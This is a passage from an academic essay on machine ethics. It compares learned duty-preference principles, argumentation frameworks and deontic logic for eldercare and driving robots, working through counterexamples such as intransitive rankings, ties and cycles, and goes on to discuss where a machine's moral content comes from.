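Adding the assumption that idling is acceptable would not save the theorem. The general definition permits such assumptions, although the worked example leaves them out. With this one added, idling supplies an attack on X, and the framework rejects X. But the framework still has no rule with the conclusion "idle", so it accepts no action.

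Liao and colleagues leave out actions that satisfy no duty, such as idling, unless no available action satisfies any duty. They reason that such actions are less preferable from the start, but their own principle can rank a harmless action that satisfies no duty above one that does a little good and a lot of harm. They miss this problem in their proof because they assume there is an argument for the top-ranked action.

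An easy repair is to give every action a rule and an assumption. In the refusal case, this adds arguments about reminding and engaging, bringing the total to 35, and warning still wins. In the other case, idling defeats X, as it should.

Even the repaired framework can give a different result from the sort when the principle does not produce a consistent ranking. For example, three actions might differ only in readiness, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Clause u5 allows a loss of 1 on readiness, so it favours the first action over the second and the second over the first, and likewise for the second and third. Liao and colleagues write an ordering as a chain in which each action is at least as good as the next, so the order 0, 1, 2 is acceptable. Yet u5 favours the third action over the first, but not the first over the third. A sorting program that started with this order and compared only neighbours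 would leave the worst action in first place.

Argumentation gives the better answer here because it includes the third action's attack on the first. Only the second action could defend the first against this attack, but the second also attacks the first. The first action therefore belongs to no extension, while each of the others belongs to one. However, a robot can get this result without arguments by checking all 30 ordered pairs and discarding any action that another beats outright, which takes no more than the 2,100 comparisons.

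The principle can also fail to rank two actions. Suppose a patient is bored, and the robot can either coax her into a game she doesn't want to start, scoring 1 on good and −1 on autonomy, or leave her alone, scoring −1 on good. All the other scores are 0. Coaxing is 2 better on good and 1 worse on autonomy. No clause holds in either direction, since u4 allows no loss of autonomy and u3 lets a gain in autonomy outweigh only 1 point of good. Neither action therefore attacks the other, so the repaired framework accepts both in a single extension, although the robot cannot do both. The sort has no basis for putting either first. The obvious remedy is to ask an ethicist, whose judgement neither method can replace.

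### Explaining the warning

The framework of Liao and colleagues also gives the robot reasons it can cite to justify its choice. Nothing attacks the assumption of the argument for warning, so that argument is in every extension, and the robot therefore warns. In terms of duties, a warning helps prevent harm, and this overrides its negative effects on the patient's autonomy and good.

The explanation for a rejected action is more informative. Suppose a relative asks why the robot did not go and charge itself. The argument for charging loses to argument 5, which relies on u7 and the acceptability of warning. Liao and colleagues explain this by saying that satisfying the duty about harm by 1, even while violating autonomy by 1, is preferable to satisfying readiness by 1. The duty about good does not affect the comparison because both actions violate it equally. Their wording leaves out what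 the relative would probably most want to hear, which is that charging scores −1 on harm, so the patient might have come to harm if the robot had gone to charge.

The robot may not need argumentation to say any of this. According to Dennis and Fisher, GenEth can already explain a choice by stating how two options compared on each feature and citing the relevant part of the principle. A programmer could also log the sorting. An entry such as "warn beat charge under u7, with a difference of 2 on harm" would contain everything in argument 5. Liao and colleagues were right that the existing agent kept such knowledge implicit, but a log would make it explicit too. The graph adds the structure of the whole decision, including the arguments that failed and what defeated them. That could be useful in a dialogue where someone keeps asking "but why?", although Liao and colleagues leave such dialogues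 to future work, and whether they would help patients is an empirical question.

The log would be more useful for some questions. After the refusal, the most natural question may be why the robot did not simply remind the patient again. The published framework contains no argument for reminding, so no other argument can defeat it, and the standard explanation of a rejected action does not apply. The sort compares reminding with the other actions and ranks it last. Reminding is worse than warning on harm, commitments and readiness, and better only on autonomy. If every action had a rule, the framework could also be used to explain why reminding was rejected.

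Both kinds of explanation cite the clause without justifying it. If the relative asked why harm should outweigh autonomy, the answer would be that ethicists judged certain cases that way and a program extracted u7 from their verdicts. Liao and colleagues had not yet represented the link between the principle and its cases, but they expect that doing so would improve the explanations.

They also hint at a use of argumentation that a sort could not easily copy. They say that other arguments can attack both the clauses of the principle and the consequences of actions, but for simplicity they allow attacks only on the consequences. If a later version allowed attacks on clauses, a nurse could argue that u7 should not apply to a patient who has formally refused all further treatment. That argument would bring in information that is not in the scores, so the framework would no longer just restate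 the sort. The Andersons' method would deal with the same objection by adding a feature or a new case and relearning the principle, which takes longer but also corrects the robot's later decisions.

### When the sensors disagree

So far, the robot's perceptions have been consistent. Now suppose that it perceives the battery as both low and fully charged, and also as abnormal. The principle can't help, because it compares scores, and the robot has to know its situation before the tree can assign any. Liao and colleagues use a separate argumentation framework for this step. The robot may assume that the battery is low, that it is full and that it is working normally. The rules are:

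1. If the battery is low, it is not full.
2. If the battery is full and working normally, it is not low.
3. The battery is abnormal.

The first two rules produce arguments that attack each other. The third rule resolves the conflict by contradicting the second rule's assumption that the battery is normal, so nothing is left to attack the claim that the battery is low. The only extension contains the conclusions that the battery is low, not full, and abnormal. The robot passes these conclusions to the decision tree and can also explain why it ignored the "full" reading.

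This is a real addition, since it lets the robot detect that its perceptions conflict and decide which to believe. But the resolution depends on the fault report. Without the third rule, the readings form a Nixon diamond, with one preferred extension in which the battery is low and another in which it is full. Liao and colleagues recognise a definite situation only if every assumption is either accepted in all extensions or rejected, so the tree would have no settled input here. The designer also chose which reading to trust when the battery is faulty. An ordinary rule, "if the readings conflict and the battery is abnormal, treat it as low", would have had the same effect, though a set of arguments is easier to extend when many sensors can contradict each other in different ways.

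In the refusal case, resolving the contradiction does not change what the robot does. With a low battery, charging scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, and reminding and engaging score −2 instead of −1. Warning is still better than charging on harm, so u7 puts it first, and the robot gives the warning before it charges.

The new scores do, however, change the order further down the list. Liao and colleagues say that the rules stay the same, but the new scores add one. Charging is now 3 better than seeking a task on readiness and 2 worse on good, which is exactly enough for u9 to favour charging. The reverse differences, −3 and 2, are exactly enough for u4 to favour seeking a task. Each action is now preferable to the other, so they are tied. If the patient took the medication and these two actions kept their scores, a robot with a failing battery might have no reason to go to its charger rather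 than seek a task.

In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson says that if competing duties are this evenly matched, the robot can pick either action when time is up. He quotes a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once made to Susan: "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." Picking either seems reasonable when two actions are equally good, but this tie looks more like a gap in the training cases. GenEth never keeps a clause that covers a negative case, so no ethicist can have judged a pair of actions with exactly this difference. If an ethicist entered the case and preferred charging, raising u4's bound on readiness from −3 to −2 would break the tie without changing the order in the original refusal case.

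## What a preference rule can and cannot express

Anderson and Anderson hold that lists of duty scores, with a principle to compare them, are enough to represent ethical preference. Their papers don't prove this, but anyone can test it by calculating from the cases and clauses they printed. The results below come from such calculations, with some invented examples, and are not the Andersons' findings unless attributed to them.

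### Any policy fits in a table

The eldercare robot's ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, so a table with one row per combination could list an action for every situation the robot can distinguish. Any policy that depends only on those perceptions fits in such a table, whether it came from a deontic code, a set of arguments or random choice. A preference rule can reproduce the table if the designer adds a single duty, "do what the table recommends", scores the recommended action 1 and the others 0, and writes one clause that requires a difference of at least 1.

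All the forms can therefore produce the same choices in a world this small. But the table would be tedious to write, and an eleventh perception would double it to 2,048 rows. Anderson and Anderson say that an exhaustive list of preferences would probably be difficult or impossible to give for a large set of actions. The table also contains no reasons for its entries. It makes more sense to compare the forms by how compact they are, how easily people can change them and what reasons they record.

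Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute about consequentialism. To "consequentialize" a theory is to restate it as an instruction to maximise the good. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which roughly becomes the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Some philosophers have speculated that every moral theory can be restated this way. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that this would make consequentialism empty. He defines consequentialism more strictly, by three conditions, and presents theories that violate each one.

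Similarly, the Andersons' claim is true but trivial if a designer may add any duty, including "follow the table". It is more interesting if the duties must be ordinary ones, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

### More of a duty never counts against an action

If the duties and their scales are fixed, a principle that favours an action will still favour it when the action does even better on some duty, because the principle's clauses contain only lower bounds.

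Conversely, any preference that depends only on differentials and never counts extra satisfaction of a duty against an action can be expressed as clauses of lower bounds. The rule has one clause for each differential that should count in an action's favour, with that differential as its list of bounds. The clause also covers every differential at least as high on every duty, and these should count in the action's favour too. Together, the clauses therefore cover every favourable differential and no others.

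This restriction is usually mild. A resident may enjoy three visits a day from the robot but find ten a nuisance. If the duty is to maximise interaction, no clause can favour three visits over ten when everything else is equal. The designer can instead score how close the robot comes to the right number of visits.

Anderson and Anderson's GenEth reflects the same restriction when it checks that the action an ethicist prefers does better than the other on at least one duty. Without such an advantage, the differential would contain no positive number, so the reversed differential would be at least as high on every duty. No principle could then cover the case without also covering its negative.

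Clauses can express a rule compactly. The eldercare principle has ten clauses with seven bounds each, or 70 numbers, while seven duties with differences from −4 to 4 allow 9⁷ = 4,782,969 differentials. But some simple rules need many clauses. One such rule is that an action is preferable if its seven differences add up to at least 1. Each of the 270,466 differentials that add up to exactly 1 needs its own clause, because lowering any of the bounds would let in a differential that adds up to 0. Written with weights, the same rule needs only seven weights of 1 and a threshold.

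### Limits and other facts that cancel out

The restriction to differences is more serious. Suppose a designer wants a robot never to cause severe harm, which scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm, however much good it would do. The robot faces two separate choices, scored on harm and good:

| Choice | First action | Second action | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: (−2, 2) | B: (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
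| C or D | C: (0, 2) | D: (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The limit rules out A but not C, which causes no harm. The designer may well prefer C to D because C does so much good, but the two pairs have identical differentials, so any principle that favours C over D also favours A over B. Adding clauses cannot help, because the difference between −2 and −1 is the same as the difference between 0 and 1.

In deontic logic the limit is a single formula, O¬s, where s means "the robot causes severe harm". A designer who uses scores can add a duty to stay within the limit, on which A scores −1 and the other actions score 0. Under one clause of the principle, a higher score on this duty is enough to make an action preferable, and every other clause requires the preferred action to score at least as high on it. B is then preferred to A. But if *both* available actions exceed the limit, they score the same on this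 duty, and the principle ranks them as though there were no limit. Infinite disvalue, taken literally, has a related defect. One lie and two lies would both be infinitely bad, so the agent would have no reason to stop at one.

The other solution is to remove every action that scores −2 on harm before subtracting the scores. This is easy to program, but the filter is applied before the principle and is not part of it. A hospital that forbids its robots to restrain patients would need such a filter, though Ross might not, since his duties can all be outweighed.

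Facts about the situation as a whole cancel out in the same way. A feature for night would always have a difference of 0, because it is night whichever action the robot takes. Such a fact can influence the choice only by changing the scores of particular actions. This gives some support to Misselhorn's (2019) objection, in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, that the rules the Andersons' system learns are rigid and ignore differences between residents. One of her examples is how often and how obtrusively a robot should intervene when someone is not moving. A resident who is afraid that something might happen to her may welcome the attention, while one who values autonomy highly may find it annoying. The principle cannot refer to these attitudes, because a resident's attitude is the same whichever action the robot takes. Either the decision tree must score "engage" differently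 for each resident, or each resident needs a separate principle.

### Testing the driving principle

The principle that GenEth learned from six driving cases is small enough to test by hand. Its duties, in order, are preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. Of its five clauses, 2 and 5 matter most here. Clause 2 requires only a gain of at least 1 on preventing collisions. Clause 5 requires at least −1 on each of the other four duties and sets no minimum for preventing collisions.

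Suppose two actions differ only in that one hits an empty parked trailer, which scores −2, and the other avoids it, which scores 0. The differential for avoiding the trailer is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 2. The differential for hitting it is (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 5. Each action is therefore preferable to the other. According to Liao and colleagues, there is then "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". This is an odd conclusion, since the only difference between the actions is that one causes a collision.

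Sorting also requires the preference to be transitive. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x must be at least as good as z. Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2013 that the relation defined by a principle is transitive. A year later they wrote that a principle can be used to define a transitive relation, which is a little weaker. The driving principle itself is not transitive, as three possible responses to the trailer show:

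| Action | Scores |
|---|---|
| x: the car takes control and stops | (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) |
| y: the car does nothing, and the driver hits the trailer | (−2, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| z: the car sounds an alarm, and the driver stops | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The alarm does at least as well as the other two actions on every duty, so it ought to come first. The principle gives these results:

| Comparison | Differential | Clauses that hold |
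|---|---|---|
| x over y | (2, 0, −2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| y over x | (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 5 |
| y over z | (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| z over y | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 5 |
| x over z | (0, 0, −2, 0, 0) | None |
| z over x | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 5 |

The principle accepts x over y and y over z, but not x over z. A program that checks only neighbouring actions would accept the orders x, y, z and y, z, x as well as z, y, x, so it could put the crash first, depending on the order in which it received the actions. Discarding every action that another beats outright solved a similar problem for the eldercare robot, but here it removes only x and leaves the crash tied with the alarm. Adding the missing comparison, x over z, would make the relation transitive for these three actions, but all three would then count as equally good.

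Fixed weights do better. Multiply the differences by 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 and add them up:

| Case | Differential for the right action | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | 4 |
| 4 | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | 7 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | 2 |

Every total is positive, so the weights reproduce all six verdicts. They also rank the alarm first, with a total of 1, while the other two actions each total −1. Raising the weight on collisions to 2 ranks the crash last and still fits the six cases. A ranking by totals is always transitive because it puts numbers in order.

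One reason Anderson and Anderson give for using inductive logic programming is their earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture the relations between duties. That proof is about refused medical treatment and does not carry over to the driving cases. For the driver slightly over the speed limit, the weights are a little more cautious than clause 4. Under clause 4, the car takes over, but the weighted total is 0, so the weights give no recommendation. This does not prove that these weights are right, since many others fit the six cases equally well.

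### What one more case would repair

Anderson and Anderson reply to such difficulties that more cases will probably refine the principle. They also give their own example of a bound that starts too low. The example has one duty, which the right action satisfies and the wrong one violates, and GenEth first learns the bound "at least −1". This bound also covers pairs of actions with equal scores, in which neither action is preferable. If these pairs count as negative cases, GenEth has to raise the bound to 1.

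One extra case would do the same for the trailer. Suppose an ethicist prefers the alarm to the crash. The negative case, (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0), satisfies clause 5, so GenEth has to tighten that clause, for example by requiring at least −1 on preventing collisions. The principle then ranks the alarm first, taking control second and the crash last, with no ties.

A slight collision would still be tied with no collision, because a difference of −1 passes the new bound. The ethicist would have done better to enter a case with a difference of only 1. Its negative would raise the bound to 0, which also excludes every larger collision. The program therefore learns more from close cases than from obvious ones. The other four duties have the same problem in clause 5, and each needs its own close case.

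More cases cannot repair every fault. In the Andersons' work on refused treatment, the ethicist preferred accepting a refusal in a case with the differential (−4, −4, 3) on not harming, doing good and autonomy. In another case the ethicist preferred trying again, with the differential (2, 2, −2). Now suppose that a patient has made a fully autonomous decision to refuse a life-saving drug, and that a nurse has four options instead of two:

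| Option | Not harming | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again to persuade him | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Give a weaker drug that he chooses | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give a weaker drug that the nurse chooses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting the refusal beats persuasion, with a difference of (−4, −4, 3). The nurse's choice of drug beats accepting the refusal, with a difference of (2, 2, −2). The patient's choice beats the nurse's, because it respects autonomy more and is otherwise the same. Persuasion beats the patient's choice, with a difference of (2, 2, −2). The preferences form a cycle, so no option is best.

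Adding another verdict cannot break this circle, because it follows from the two existing verdicts, the use of differences and the assumption that respecting autonomy is good. The patient in the first verdict refused because of long-standing beliefs, whereas the patient in the second had convinced himself that he did not have cancer. The differences leave out this fact, so the rule treats a compromise for one man as though it were a choice for the other. The ethicist has to change the scale, for example by giving much more than 2 points for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. The original program could not run into this problem because it compared only two actions, but a robot that sorts a longer list could.

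### After a duty has been broken

Once the surgeon Jones has failed to operate, standard deontic logic derives a contradiction about what he ought to tell his patient. A preference rule avoids it. Give each course of action a score for saving the patient and another for keeping the patient correctly informed:

| Course of action | Saving | Informing |
|---|---|---|
| Operate and tell | 2 | 1 |
| Operate without telling | 2 | −1 |
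| Do neither | −2 | 0 |
| Tell without operating | −2 | −1 |

A rule with two clauses is enough. One action is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 higher on saving, or if it scores at least 1 higher on informing and no lower on saving. This ranks the four courses of action in the order of the table. While Jones can still operate, he should operate and tell the patient. Once he can't, only the last two rows are left, and he should say nothing. The advice is right in both cases, and there is no contradiction because the rule contains no statements of obligation.

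It also does not record what went wrong. After the failure, saying nothing beats a false announcement by (0, 1). On a day when nobody needs surgery, saying nothing scores (0, 0) and a false announcement (0, −1), so the difference is again (0, 1), although the surgeon has abandoned no one. The −2 for saving, before subtraction, does not establish a breach either, because it might also describe a patient whom no one could have saved. A breach means that Jones could have done what he ought to have done and did not, so a program has to remember his earlier options to record one.

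*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) treats the ability to reason about such breaches as a key strength of deontic logic. The researchers tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on a simulated agent. The agent had a duty to make the probability of reaching a checkpoint at least 0.7. If it slipped north towards a playground, it had a new duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it could try again. The researchers forced the agent north and verified that the new duty held there. An agent that only maximised its reward might also return to the start, but engineers would have no statement of the second duty to check.

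A designer can give a preference rule some of this ability by adding memory. The eldercare robot already has perceptions that record its history, such as whether it has given a reminder or a warning. The designer could add the perception "the robot has broken a promise to this patient" and the action "apologise", scored on a duty to repair wrongs, which was on Ross's list. The robot would then apologise when it should, but another part of the program would have to decide when the robot had broken a promise, by comparing what it owed with what it did. A timer is enough to detect a missed reminder, but a program that checks a care contract with deadlines and exceptions would start to resemble a small deontic logic.

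### When every action is bad

Suppose a resident has fallen and the robot cannot call for help. It can leave him alone while it finds a nurse, which scores −1 on harm, or try to lift him and risk breaking his hip, which scores −2. Liao and colleagues allow for situations in which no action satisfies any duty, and say that the most preferable action would then be among those that violate duties least, so the robot would go to find a nurse.

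If a robot's code forbids both leaving a fallen resident and risking injury to him, the robot cannot prove either action permissible. Under the method of Bringsjord and colleagues, it then stops and asks its overseers. People can tell from the stop that something is wrong with the situation or the code, but the resident stays on the floor until they answer.

If the designer has also written, as a necessary truth, that the robot will either leave the resident or lift him, the code is inconsistent in standard deontic logic. The two prohibitions imply that neither should happen, while the necessary truth implies that one of them should. Instead of stopping as it should, the prover could then derive any conclusion, including that it is permissible to lift the resident or to throw him out of the window.

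Writing a prohibition as a preference has the opposite weakness. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built a deontic rescue vehicle that treats its norm against hazard zones as a preference for states that avoid them. Before each move, the vehicle looks for an alternative that leads to a preferable state. If it finds none, it carries out the original move, so a vehicle with hazards on every side would drive into one.

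When every action is bad, a ranking may leave something out. This depends partly on whether genuine moral dilemmas exist, which moral philosophers have not settled. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defines a genuine moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent does something morally wrong whatever she does. By "wrong" he means an appropriate ground for blame or guilt, and he notes that the question matters less if the word means something weaker. If there are no such dilemmas, the least bad action is the right one, and a ranking can identify it. If there are some, the robot should still do the least bad thing, but a ranking cannot express that this action is still wrong.

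Consequentialists have the same difficulty. Brown's definition of consequentialism includes "no moral dilemmas" as one of its three conditions, so on his account a theory that allows dilemmas cannot be restated as consequentialism. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) argues that attempts to fit dilemmas into consequentialism either produce them in cases that do not seem to contain any or rely on unsupported assumptions about matters such as value and permission.

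An engineer can act before philosophers agree. The robot can rank its actions, perform the top-ranked one, and alert a human if that action's own score on harm is below zero. "Stop and ask" can also be one of the actions, with a score that worsens as waiting becomes more dangerous. Both measures are simple, but the alert depends on scores that the principle discards.

### Promises and other people's duties

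The preference rule ranks actions at one moment, but a promise lasts until somebody keeps it. In their story about the eldercare robot ETHEL, Anderson and Anderson therefore give the robot a list of tasks. When a resident asks for something, the robot adds the task to the list with a set of duty scores. If the resident postpones a reminder, the robot adjusts the reminder's scores. The robot removes a task after finishing it. The list records the robot's commitments, and the preference rule only ranks the tasks on it.

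The scores must reflect how an action will later affect the agent's ability to keep its promise. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that a user has ordered to rescue John. On the way, it detects another victim, Sheila. An agent that adds up utility and avoids hazards turns aside to pick her up and is then too late for John. The agent they call dutiful first checks whether it could pick her up and still reach John in time. It finds that it could not, so it goes to John first and then makes a detour for a third victim, Max.

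A clause can express the dutiful agent's check. "John can still be rescued" becomes a duty with a score of 1 or −1, and every clause requires a difference of at least 0 on that duty. A planner has to work out the score from the distances and the time remaining. This fits the Andersons' view that time changes the values of features but is not part of the principle. But somebody has to realise that the commitment needs its own feature, because a concern for lives and a ban on hazards were not enough to protect it.

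A preference rule is less suited to expressing other agents' duties. "The pharmacist ought to have refilled the medicine cabinet" is not about any of the robot's options. The robot could also score and sort the pharmacist's options, but this would only show what would be best for her to do, not what her duty is. It might be best if the cook refilled the cabinet on his way past, yet nobody could blame him for not doing it. Deontic logics with agents, such as Cignarale's, can state whose duty it is. A robot that works alone with one resident may never need such statements, but a robot on a ward has to know whom to ask for the missing pills and what to do if that person has already failed to supply them.

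### One rule and a tower of cans

Applying even a simple rule requires a lot of knowledge about the world. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot in a room with towers of soda cans. Its only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to somebody else. The operator then steers it in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight ahead. The robot drives into the tower because it does not know that this will knock the cans down.

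The programmer can add that inference. But the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may fall on it. If the robot can also throw things or repaint the cans, there are many more consequences to consider. Briggs connects this with the frame problem. Misselhorn says researchers largely regard the technical version, about what an action leaves unchanged, as solved. The wider version arises because any new information might matter, and she says it is nowhere near solved. A robot that knows too few consequences breaks its rule by accident, while one that considers every possible consequence may spend so long looking for tricks that it never does any work.

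People can also lie to the robot. In a later version of the story, the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot believes him. Briggs then has the robot trust its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given him the red tower. In the next version, the robot stops believing anything it is told after an unethical order, which defeats the liar but makes the robot useless to honest people who have mixed up the towers. To tell liars from honest people, the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the command will do and still wants it carried out. It could object that going straight will knock down the red tower, and see whether the operator apologises.

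A preference rule, a deontic code and a set of arguments all need this knowledge. "Go straight" gets a bad score only if something has predicted the crash, and a prover needs the same prediction as a premise. However, deontic logics and argumentation frameworks can express and reason about some of this knowledge themselves, while a preference rule receives only the resulting scores. The logics later developed at Rensselaer have operators for beliefs and intentions, so a designer can state all three of Briggs's conditions in the same language as the rule about towers. In an argumentation framework, the operator's claim about the colour can attack the sensor's reading, and evidence that the sensor works can attack the claim.

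Misselhorn also reports an argument by the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons that, because of the frame problem, exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality. Horgan and Timmons think a partial system is still possible. If they are right, neither a complete deontic code nor a complete list of duties is possible, and the robot's builders must expect that it will one day encounter a fact that nobody thought to include.

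## Where the moral content comes from

Whichever form a designer chooses, somebody has to supply the ethical content. Anderson and Anderson complain that general logics adhere to no particular ethical theory and do not provide the principles an autonomous system needs. They make this criticism of both deontic logic and prospective logic, in which a program looks ahead at hypothetical futures before it chooses. If they are right, a designer with a theorem prover still lacks the ethical principles it would reason from.

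### Neutral on purpose

The Rensselaer group would accept this description but deny that it is a fault. In their method, humans choose the ethical code and the logic enforces it. This has practical advantages. A hospital that changes its policy on painkillers can rewrite the code and keep the prover, and choosing the software does not commit an engineer to either Kantianism or utilitarianism.

Other researchers also want neutrality between moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a machine compare actions by arguing from the standpoint of each possible outcome, including the bad ones. It lists the ability to work with several moral theories among the requirements for such a system. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) presents its model's ability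 to express utilitarianism, W. D. Ross's pluralism and other theories as an attraction.

However, a logic is not perfectly neutral, and a designer who picks one for its convenience can also be taking a position in moral philosophy. Standard deontic logic includes the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so it rules out genuine moral dilemmas whatever moral code is added to it. Cignarale's logic requires agents to maximise expected value.

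The Andersons' charge combines two complaints, but in their own work one applies without the other. Their program Jeremy used a decision procedure from Bentham's theory, but they rejected the theory. Ross's theory has no such procedure, so they had to get their principles from judged cases.

The Andersons' program GenEth is about as neutral between ethical theories as a logic is. The Andersons say that, to minimise bias, they commit only to a scheme of features, degrees and duties, and take the particular ones from cases. A strict utilitarian could enter total happiness as the only feature and get a one-clause principle that more happiness is better. GenEth does have a real advantage over a theorem prover, because it includes a procedure for getting principles out of people, but that procedure doesn't commit it to an ethical theory.

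### What the ethicists put in

The Andersons summarise their method in four steps on their website, Machine Ethics. The first step is to find cases where people generally agree on the preferable action. The ethicists must also agree on which features of those cases matter and to what degree. For the eldercare robot, an ethicist also supplies the examples used to build the decision tree that scores the robot's actions. People have already made most of the difficult judgements before the principle compares two lists of numbers.

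A single score can change the recommendation for the patient who refused a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his refusal scored 2 on autonomy, and the learned principle recommends accepting it. Someone who thinks that a strict religious upbringing puts a person under pressure might give it only 1. The differential on autonomy then falls from 3 to 2, no clause favours accepting, and the principle recommends trying again to persuade him. Philosophers have written whole books about whether such choices are autonomous, but the program represents that dispute only as a choice between 1 and 2.

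The choice of category can matter as much as the degree. Suppose a resident refuses a painkiller. One ethicist counts the pain as harm, so notifying an overseer scores 2 higher on preventing harm, and the Andersons' medication principle favours notifying. Another counts the relief as a benefit of one degree. Notifying then scores 2 higher on benefit, but the principle requires a difference of 3, so the robot leaves the resident alone. The ethicists can disagree in this way even if both accept every clause of the principle. In the Andersons' story about the robot ETHEL, the resident's medicine is first a matter of doing good and later one of preventing harm.

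Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reason for it. Two ethicists may both want a car to take control from a driver who is far over the speed limit, one because the driver is breaking the law and the other because the driver might kill somebody. The Andersons' scores for this case record a difference on the speed limit and none on imminent harm, which matches the first ethicist's reason. On an empty desert road the two ethicists would disagree, and the car would follow the view of whichever one had assigned the scores.

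### Deploying machines only where experts agree

Anderson and Anderson think ethicists will probably reach a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems. They think it would be unwise to let such systems operate in areas where ethicists cannot agree. They suspect that people underestimate how much agreement there is, because people discuss hard cases rather than settled ones.

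The last point is surely right, since nobody writes papers about whether a robot should fetch a book for someone who cannot reach it. The policy also stops a manufacturer from settling a moral controversy by shipping a product. It resembles the Rensselaer group's rule against building robots for life-or-death work unless people can state the governing principles clearly. The two rules would rule out different machines, however, because a hospital can write a clear code that half its doctors reject, and ethicists can agree on every case without being able to state the principle behind their verdicts.

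But the policy applies to whole domains, and contested cases also arise in domains that look uncontroversial. If a robot reminds someone to take their pills and the person refuses, it faces a small case of refused treatment, the dilemma on which the outside ethicists disagreed most with the Andersons' principles. The policy also gives no threshold for consensus, and keeping a machine out has moral drawbacks of its own. If a care home is short of staff and doesn't use the robot, some residents will miss their medication. Meanwhile, carmakers already sell cars that brake by themselves, without having waited for ethicists to agree.

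Restricting the robot's choices would be more workable than restricting its domain. The robot could act alone where the experts agree and leave other decisions to a person, as it already does when it notifies an overseer. Somebody must still decide which choices are contested, and the robot may not save the nurse much work if it calls her about every one.

Consensus can also be wrong. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. A robot trained on cases that doctors agreed on in 1961 would have learned to withhold the diagnosis, and its principle would have fitted those cases perfectly.

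### From what people think to what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to getting ethics from people's behaviour or intuitions. They appeal to the gap between "is" and "ought", arguing that premises that only describe the world do not entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Many people behave in racist ways, but it does not follow that they should. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, and Microsoft shut it down after some of them taught it racist and misogynistic abuse.

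Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, closes the gap. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but the new premise then needs a justification, which no description of human behaviour can provide. They also think that choosing better people to learn from does not help much. They cite experiments, including several by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which irrelevant factors such as the order of the cases changed professional philosophers' moral verdicts as well as other people's. If designers need sound principles to decide which training data to trust, they cannot get those principles from the data without arguing in a circle.

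The objection does not apply to GenEth in quite the same way as it applies to Tay. "The car ought to take control here" is already a claim about what ought to happen, so a program that generalises from such claims never derives an "ought" from an "is". That inference comes one step earlier, when "the car ought to take control" is derived from "ethicists agree that the car ought to take control". It requires the premise that ethicists are reliable about such cases, which the experiments call into question. The Andersons could answer that the experiments mostly used hard dilemmas, whereas they use clear cases, in which the order of presentation should matter less. This seems a fair reply to the worry about order, though it would not have helped with the cancer patients, because GenEth can only detect contradictions between verdicts and would miss a bias that they all share.

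### Principles from theory, facts from data

Kim and colleagues want moral theory to supply a machine's principles and machine learning to supply only its facts. They start with an *action plan*, which combines an agent's reasons with the action the agent thinks they justify. In their main example, someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with taking it. They write the plan as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where C(a) is agent a's reasons, A(a) is the action, and ⇒ₐ means that a regards the reasons as justifying the action.

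Their generalisation principle descends from Kant. If someone's reasons justify an action, they justify it for everyone to whom the same reasons apply. The plan therefore has to pass this test:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone with his reasons could steal while he still gets away with it. He can't, because the shop would install security, so the plan is unethical. Kim and colleagues call the formula a *test proposition*. Ethics requires it to be true, and whether it is true depends on evidence about the world, such as a survey asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

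They add a principle of utility and a principle of autonomy, and work each through examples:

| Principle | What the agent must be able to believe | Example | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them | An ambulance uses its siren whenever this would get it there sooner | Whether drivers would still give way if ambulances used sirens on every trip |
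| Utility | No other ethical action available would produce more total expected utility | A car pulls into moving traffic without waiting for a gap | Whether local drivers expect this and make room |
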